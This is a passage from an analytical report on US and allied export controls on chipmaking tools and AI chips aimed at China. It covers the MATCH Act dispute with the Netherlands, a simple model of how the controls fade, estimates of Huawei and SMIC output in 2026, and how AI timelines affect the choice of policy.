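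The second way to hold a coalition together is to compensate the members that lose most. The argument for this is that the costs fall unevenly. If controls on chipmaking tools slow China's military progress, every ally benefits, and American AI companies also gain a commercial advantage, but a few firms bear much of the lost revenue. ASML made a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, according to IO+, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14–15%. Based on 2025 revenue, that is €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year.

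Dassen's estimate seems high for servicing alone. Eastland reports that ASML expects only about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the estimate implies losing nearly three-quarters of that revenue. Perhaps he assumes that Chinese customers won't buy machines they can't maintain. Any compensation scheme would also have difficulty checking such estimates, because the firm claiming the loss knows the most about it and benefits from a large figure. The last important supplier to join could also demand far more than its losses.

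Besides cash, compensation could include lower tariffs, joint research or orders from factories in friendly countries. Pax Silica, a partnership that the United States launched in December 2025, comes closest to this approach. Its members promise to work together on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres, and to invest in one another's industries. Japan and South Korea signed its founding declaration, while the Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign there. The declaration does not require signatories to control exports.

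The third way is compulsion, through the foreign direct product rule and similar American powers. Its main advantage is speed. Chinese factories used the eleven months between the American controls of October 2022 and the start of the Dutch ones to stock up on tools. An American rule that covered foreign tools from the first day would have left no such gap. Compulsion can also be more complete, because it does not require every supplier country's parliament to act. It may suit some allied governments too, because they can tell Beijing that they had no choice.

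The disadvantages of imposing American controls on allied firms take longer to appear. In the Siberian pipeline dispute, European governments ordered their firms to ignore an American ban, and Washington gave way. The EU still has a 1996 law that can forbid European companies to obey particular foreign laws, but American export controls are not on its list. The law also failed to keep most large European firms in Iran after 2018, because they valued the American market more. ASML would probably comply with American controls too, because it needs American parts.

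Firms can respond by designing American parts out of their products, as European satellite makers did. Some Chinese buyers began removing American technology from their production early. In 2019, when no important American control yet applied to it, YMTC assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to this work, according to CSIS. A Japanese toolmaker with such customers has a commercial reason to offer machines without American parts. Replacing the most specialised parts would take many years, but the toolmaker has much more reason to start if it is compelled to follow American controls than if the allies agree on a common rule.

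### The MATCH Act

Washington has so far exempted Japanese and Dutch tools from the broadest version of the foreign direct product rule, but the MATCH Act would make that exemption conditional. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) says the bill is meant to close critical gaps in the controls.

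The original text would have banned selling China immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in very cold wafers. It would also have restricted sales, spare parts and servicing for all factories of five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei). According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, this would automatically have covered any subsidiary they later set up, whereas officials now have to add such firms to the Entity List one by one. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States imposed its own on their companies.

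Baumgartner then offered a House committee a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gave allies 240 days and allowed one extension of up to 60 days. The Commerce Department could grant the extension only if it certified, with the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones.

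The replacement also changed how officials would choose the equipment. They would have to list any tool or component that no country of concern makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's, and review the list every year. This test is close to the definition of a chokepoint and concentrates the strictest rules on products that China can't replace. But the text also set a minimum list that included all equipment in certain existing control categories, whether or not it passed the test.

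If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department could extend American controls to its firms in several ways. It could restrict their supply of American components, withdraw their exemptions, or claim authority over any machine with controlled American content, however little. It could also cover machines with foreign-made chips if American technology had probably helped to make those chips. A Dutch firm that removed every American part would still fall under the law if its machine contained an ordinary modern chip. But it would have less to fear from a cutoff of American parts, the threat that makes foreign firms obey.

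Some foreign companies would not lose from the restrictions. The text exempted existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, which protects South Korean and Taiwanese factories there. The restrictions also applied to Chinese toolmakers, so allied firms could no longer sell parts to their future competitors.

The committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. Baumgartner also proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). By mid-July lawmakers were moving to include it along with two bills on AI chips, and Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

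Dutch ministers had been lobbying in Washington since at least June. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) describes two visits within a short time, after which the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated. In November his government formally rejected the bill, calling its reach into Dutch territory "unacceptable" and saying that it preferred to judge exports case by case. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

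Two members of the European Parliament, the Dutch liberal Bart Groothuis and the German social democrat Bernd Lange, object that Washington applies its principles selectively. IO+ explains that the bill would stop ASML from selling older lithography machines to China, while American companies could still sell China advanced AI chips. The argument was strong while Washington was approving sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s, but it has weakened since Nvidia stopped shipping them. It would weaken further if Congress passed the two bills on AI chips at the same time.

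The allies also have reason to suspect a commercial motive. The replacement text would forbid any extension that harmed American companies' technological leadership over allied ones. American toolmakers have lost the right to service many machines in China, while their competitors have kept it. Equal treatment would therefore benefit the American companies even if it did not reduce Chinese chip production.

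On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports that the version Scott approved still begins with negotiation and then directs the administration to impose controls on foreign firms. Lawmakers had softened an earlier ban on servicing, so ASML could maintain restricted machines with American permission. This may not be a real concession, since officials could still refuse nearly every request.

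The negotiating period would also give Chinese factories time to stockpile again. With the full extension, the committee's version allowed 300 days, almost as long as the wait for the Dutch in 2022 and 2023. That version would have required officials to take interim steps against stockpiling before they granted the extension.

### When a stricter rule loses a supplier

The supplier-share formula can show how much a coalition would lose by pressing a reluctant member too hard. Suppose the coalition's members have 99% of the supply and a moderate common rule doubles their prices for the target. If the coalition tries to turn that rule into a total ban, the possible outcomes with σ at 5 are as follows.

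| Outcome | Factor by which the target's costs rise |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the moderate rule | 1.93 |
| Members with 49% of supply ban sales, and those with 50% keep the moderate rule | 2.22 |
| Members with 90% ban sales, and those with 9% drop their controls | 1.78 |
| Everyone bans sales | 3.16 |

The attempt backfires only in the third case. In this example, the ban hurts the target less than the moderate rule once suppliers with more than about 6% of the market leave. If the reluctant members keep their old rules instead of leaving, the target is worse off than before, but by much less than under a common ban.

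So far the Dutch dispute resembles the second case. The Netherlands has objected loudly but has not loosened its controls of 2023 or 2024. The more likely danger is that Dutch officials grant licences more freely or put less effort into inspections because they resent the rule. That would weaken the controls even though the coalition formally remained as broad as before.

A common rule can avoid this by rewarding governments that adopt it. In its 2022 controls on Russia, Washington exempted countries with similar rules from its foreign direct product rule. South Korea was not initially exempt, but it announced matching controls within days and won the exemption. This broadened the coalition and made South Korea's rules stricter.

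The committee's version of the MATCH Act used the same inducement. Once an ally had adopted equivalent controls, American officials could lift US controls on its exports and leave the licensing to its own government. If the ally later weakened its rules or became lax in licensing, the officials would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days. The Dutch accepted a similar bargain in 2024 for ASML's two older machines, but the MATCH Act would set stricter terms for the same exemption. They would have to refuse licences by default for every listed machine and require licences for the servicing they still allow.

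## How long the controls can hold back the target

Each further year of controls denies the target another year's worth of chips, which widens the gap in computing power. But it also gives the target's own firms another year to improve, and in that time new suppliers may enter the market and the governments that run the controls may tire of the cost. Even supporters expect the controls to become less effective. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* calls them critical to American strategy but concludes that they can at best slow Chinese efforts.

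### A simple model of fading controls

Suppose a control at first denies the target a share d of the computing power it wants to buy, and the denied share then shrinks at a constant rate λ. After t years the control denies d·e^(−λt). Adding this up over T years gives

total denial = d(1 − e^(−λT))/λ

in units of one year's wanted supply. It is easier to think of λ as a half-life, the time in which the denied share falls by half, which equals 0.693/λ.

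A control that initially denies 70% of wanted supply and has a half-life of three years has a decay rate, λ, of 0.231 per year. After six years the denied share has halved twice, to 17.5%, and the total supply denied is 0.7 × 0.75 / 0.231, or about 2.27 years' worth. A stricter control that starts at 90% but has a half-life of two years denies the same total over six years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the initial denied share, d, or λ for AI chips.

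| Years in force | 70% at first, half-life of 3 years | 90% at first, half-life of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.52 |

The stricter control denies the target more than the looser one for a little over two years and less after that, so its cumulative total is larger before year six and smaller afterwards.

This version holds the target's demand constant, but demand for AI chips is growing fast. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the target's demand grows at a rate g, the total denied becomes d(e^((g−λ)T) − 1)/(g − λ). With 2.5-fold annual growth, g is 0.916, and the longer-lasting control overtakes the stricter one after about 3.3 years instead of six. Over six years, the longer-lasting control denies 61 times the target's initial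 annual demand, compared with 47 times for the stricter one.

Growth also limits the lasting effect of denying chips early. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chips from the latest year make up three-fifths of all the computing power ever sold, and those more than four years old make up less than 3%. A control that works well at first and then collapses therefore leaves only a small gap a few years later, unless the target's rivals used the time to gain a permanent advantage.

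Stricter rules mainly raise d. Recruiting another supplier raises d if that supplier was replacing blocked sales, and it also lowers λ because fewer outside suppliers are free to expand. The example assumes that stricter rules shorten the half-life, but this is disputed.

A constant λ is also a simplification. Years of research on a machine bring the target no benefit until the machine works, and then the denied share may drop suddenly. The share can also rise for a while if the best foreign chips improve faster than the target's own.

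### Chinese chips, memory and machines in 2026

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider, because Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. With the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the figure is still only 6%.

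CFR, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, reached similar figures in December 2025. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, including 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it put Huawei's computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives less than 1%, but counts only Huawei's 750,000 newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors.

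Huawei could not make even this many chips with Chinese parts alone. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the Ascends made in 2026 contain high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled from Samsung or got through smugglers, and that the stockpile runs out this year. Half of the Ascends use slower, cheaper memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

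Progress in one part may not close the overall gap. In the same estimates, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same two years. The gap for chips with Chinese memory is the product of the two, so it narrows only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

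Huawei is more optimistic. In September it said that the Ascend 960 would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule and with double the performance, and that the 970 would follow in 2028 (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). The company also admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei connects 384 chips in one system, compared with Nvidia's 72, which partly makes up for each chip being weaker.

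The supply shortage starts at SMIC, the only Chinese chip manufacturer that mass-produces 7-nanometre processors, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a plan to raise production at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, with a goal of 500,000 for 2030.

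A large share of the chips on SMIC's wafers don't work. According to a commentary from the Asia Society, which favours the controls, the usable share, or yield, of SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process is about a third of TSMC's, and the process costs 40–50% more. If that extra cost is per wafer, each usable chip costs more than four times as much as one of TSMC's. Without EUV machines, SMIC also can't pack transistors as tightly, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's to stay roughly twice as dense through 2030.

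SMIC's financial results are weaker evidence of progress in AI processors than they appear. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with factories running at 97.3% of capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. But in August its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the rise in shipments mainly to AI-related demand for other kinds of chip, such as power-management chips.

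The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK hynix started commercial production of HBM3E in 2024. That suggests a lag of two years, but people familiar with CXMT put it at three to five, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports yields of only 20% to 30%. CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the stock market in July and plans to expand capacity in 2027, so its output could grow quickly if yields improve.

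Chinese lithography has also advanced, though mostly in older technology. In July, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported, citing a single source, that a Shanghai company was making immersion machines for delivery to major Chinese chipmakers this year. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes this as a step towards limited commercial deployment. SMIC already uses immersion machines for its best chips, so working Chinese versions would protect it from a ban on new Dutch ones but would not let it make finer patterns.

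Chinese EUV machines are much further away. In October the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source with a claimed output of 15 watts, but did not switch it on. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, an ASML demonstration machine produced about 10 watts in 2007, and even the 125 to 150 watts of a much later model was far too little for mass production. Langdao Silex probably also measures its output at a point in the system where the figure is higher. It expects to need three to five years to commercialise the source, and a complete machine also needs precise optics, among other things. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese production of advanced lithography machines before 2030.

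Chinese firms are therefore advancing at every stage, but the best foreign chips are improving at least as fast. For AI chips, λ may so far be close to zero. It is clearly higher for the simpler chipmaking tools, where Chinese firms' share of their home market has more than doubled since 2021. One would expect this difference if the half-life depends mainly on how hard the product is to make.

### Whether the controls caused the progress

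China was trying to replace foreign chips and tools long before Washington restricted them. CSIS traces the policy to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. Under a 2015 roadmap, Chinese firms were to make immersion lithography machines and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025, and EUV machines before 2030. If the July report is right, the immersion machines entered production about a year and a half late.

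The funding also started before the main American rules of 2022. The toolmaker AMEC received state investment in 2015, and its rival Naura received $1.3 billion in 2021. The Asia Society commentary says that Beijing has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips since 2014 and lost billions of that to waste and fraud.

American restrictions strengthened China's resolve to build up its own chip industry. In April 2018 Washington cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American chips, and Xi Jinping treated the episode as a turning point in later speeches. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. CSIS accepts this as strong evidence that controls increased the desire for Chinese chipmaking equipment, but argues that they also made the equipment harder to develop, because the 2022 rules stopped Chinese toolmakers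 from legally buying American parts and expertise.

To see which effect was stronger, CSIS collected figures on research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, with no obvious jump when the strictest controls arrived. This is evidence against the idea that the controls started the boom, but the figures end in 2024 and leave out Huawei's own toolmaking subsidiaries. Chinese factories were also stockpiling foreign machines in those years, which may have temporarily reduced orders for Chinese ones. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen quickly since, which could be a delayed effect of the controls.

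CSIS also points to electric vehicles and solar cells, where Chinese firms advanced quickly without any controls. These cases don't show how controls affect an industry, and chipmaking tools are much more complex.

The best evidence on the other side is the study of the 2007 American rule, which found that affected Chinese firms raised their research spending by nearly half after it. The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes most of SMIC's recovery to export controls, which keep Chinese AI chip orders away from TSMC. The timing doesn't fit well, because SMIC's factories ran at only about 75% of capacity in 2023, the year after the October 2022 rules, and it was still cutting prices in 2024. A worldwide AI boom and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese came later and probably explain much of the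 recovery.

The controls may have helped Huawei most in software. Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, are one reason developers stay with its chips, and supporters of looser rules want to keep the Chinese dependent on them. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it had optimised for Huawei's chips and software with help from Huawei's engineers. It did not give Nvidia early access. The price of the chip that best suits V4 has since risen by about 20%. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, 60 Chinese technology executives indicated that firms planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30%.

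Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training too. But Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for the next few years when they can get them. The controls have plausibly sped up the adoption of Chinese chips more than their improvement, which depends on machines that China can't quickly replace, even with money and determination.

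If every Ascend made in 2026 existed only because of the controls, the controls would have added 880,000 H100 equivalents to Huawei's output. The American licences approved by May covered chips with slightly more computing power than that, and Chinese companies had asked for nearly four times as many chips as were licensed. Free sales could therefore have supplied several times what the controls added. The real difference would have been smaller, because the companies may not have bought everything they requested and Beijing held up most of the approved chips. It could also reverse later, since in the model, controls that speed up indigenisation reduce total supply for some years before they increase it.

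### What policy reversals do

When Washington lifts a control, the target can buy the product again but still has a reason to develop a replacement. A Chinese company that lost access to the H20, regained it and then heard that it could buy the H200 has to plan for another ban. CSIS concluded in late 2024 that no American policy would persuade Beijing to give up its goal of replacing American chip technology, and that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

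*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who call the switch to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. The Global Times has an interest in making the controls look futile, but its claim also weakens the case for relaxing them, because if the switch will happen anyway, selling China more Nvidia chips won't prevent it.

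Chinese chip designers didn't visibly suffer while Washington was approving H200 sales. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose by 108% at Cambricon and by 147% at Moore Threads. This is only a partial test, because few of the approved chips arrived. Larger shipments might have taken customers from both companies.

Geopolitechs argues that Nvidia could remain shut out of the Chinese market even after controls are relaxed, once customers trust local supply and developers have committed to Chinese software. If so, loosening a control early might preserve some dependence on American chips, whereas loosening it after several years would mainly give China more computing power.

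Buyers can also stock up while sales are temporarily allowed. Huawei bought Samsung memory before the December 2024 restriction and was still putting it into chips in 2026, so part of that control's effect was delayed by more than a year. If a government alternates between allowing and banning sales, buyers may be able to meet much of their need during each ban with what they bought before it.

We can include the risk of repeal in the model by adding it to λ. Suppose the 70% control with a three-year half-life also has an 18% chance each year that its government will permanently abandon it. Its expected total over six years falls from 2.27 to 1.50 years' worth of supply. Allies make a similar calculation, since a Dutch minister who expects Washington to trade the controls away gains little by giving up sales now.

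Governments still need to change technical limits as chips improve. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* recommends flexible rules because nobody knows how the technology will develop. Changing the limits needn't damage credibility if buyers and allies can see that the purpose of the controls hasn't changed. Licensing a much stronger chip in return for a fee made that hard to believe.

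### The gap in computing power and the gap in models

Estimates of the American lead in computing power vary because they measure different things.

| Comparison | American lead | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power that has ended up in each country since 2022 | About 7 times | Leaves out what Chinese firms rent abroad |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's | About 25 times | Leaves out China's imports and other Chinese designers |
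| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre against Huawei's Horinger centre | About 14 times | Compares single sites |
| Computing power that each country's firms can use in 2027 | About 6 times | Forecast that assumes present policies |

For the first comparison, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also made the estimates for Nvidia and Huawei and for the two data centres, and Rhodium Group made the estimate in the last row. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), figures for verified Chinese systems are lower bounds because information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than counts of known chips suggest, but no plausible correction would remove it.

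A sevenfold lead amounts to only about two years at the present pace of 2.5-fold growth a year. If both countries keep growing at that pace, in late 2028 China will have roughly what the United States has now, and the lead will still be sevenfold.

The gap between the best US and Chinese models is much smaller. It is 2.7 percentage points in performance, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index 2026 as cited by *US vs China*, a website that collects figures on the AI race. Leading models change every few months, so any figure goes out of date quickly. But the gap narrowed while the controls were in force, so anyone who expected them to widen the US lead in model quality within three years was wrong.

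Chinese developers' results do not rule out an effect from the controls. Models improve by roughly the same amount each time developers multiply their computing power by a given factor, so a large difference in chips can produce a small difference in scores. These developers also had Nvidia chips to train on, so their results show what they could do when some chips still got through.

Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. The Asia Society commentary reports that after Zhipu AI released its GLM 4.7 model, demand overwhelmed its servers, and the company limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the previous daily number. DeepSeek's service has frequent slowdowns. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Lower prices and a poorer home market must explain some of that gap,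 so its size doesn't measure the shortage of chips. Chinese models still account for nearly 30% of the world's use of open-source AI, according to the same commentary. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own chips, so Chinese developers can gain users abroad without supplying the computing power.

A small gap between models could therefore exist whether or not the controls are working. If Chinese models kept pace while the gap in computing power grew much wider, that would be strong evidence against the controls, because computing power would then matter less than it must for them to work. If Chinese developers fall behind as training runs grow, the current small gap will have been temporary.

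### Short and long AI timelines

How much the later years matter depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between countries. The International Center for Law & Economics treats this as the central question and contrasts two views. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an American developer that competes with Chinese ones, predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, which would justify strict controls at once. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that the controls can work if advances take a decade or more, since China could build its own industry in the meantime.

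If the decisive period lasts two years, only the supply denied in those two years counts. In the first version of the model, the stricter control denies 1.30 years' worth of supply and the longer-lasting one denies 1.12. Recruiting allies also takes time. The Netherlands took eleven months to follow the American rules of October 2022, which is almost half of a two-year period.

A short timeline also changes which controls are worth tightening. Restrictions on finished chips, memory and rented computing power take effect quickly. Given China's stockpiles, a new ban on selling chipmaking machines would probably take effect too late, though a ban on servicing them might not. If decisive AI is coming very soon, controls on Malaysian data centres therefore matter more than future Dutch export licences.

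Over ten years the order reverses, and the longer-lasting control denies 2.73 years' worth of supply, compared with 2.52 for the other. The difference is larger if demand keeps growing. By then most of China's chips may come from its own factories, so its computing power will depend on the chipmaking machines it can buy, maintain or copy. Dutch and Japanese firms supply many of those machines, so keeping their governments in the coalition matters more than denying China one more generation of Nvidia chips.

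Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can (Chan 2026). If the policymakers are right that the benefits come from wide use, there may be no decisive moment, and each year's supply of computing power will matter for as long as the rivalry lasts. But an American or Chinese company could still reach a decisive capability that Beijing had not planned for.

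Nobody knows how long the contest will last, so a government has to weigh a short one against a long one. In the example with constant demand, the stricter control gains 0.18 years' worth of supply if the contest lasts two years and loses 0.21 if it lasts ten. A government that valued denial equally in both cases would choose the stricter control only if it thought the short contest somewhat more likely than not. A government that thought AI would decide the rivalry within two years might value denial in those years so highly that it would choose the stricter control even if the short contest had only a modest probability.

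The choice is this stark only where strictness makes a control end sooner. Pressing the Netherlands too hard could shorten the life of the lithography controls. But catching more smugglers of American-designed chips raises d without driving any supplier out of the coalition, and it may lengthen the half-life by keeping foreign memory out of Huawei's chips.
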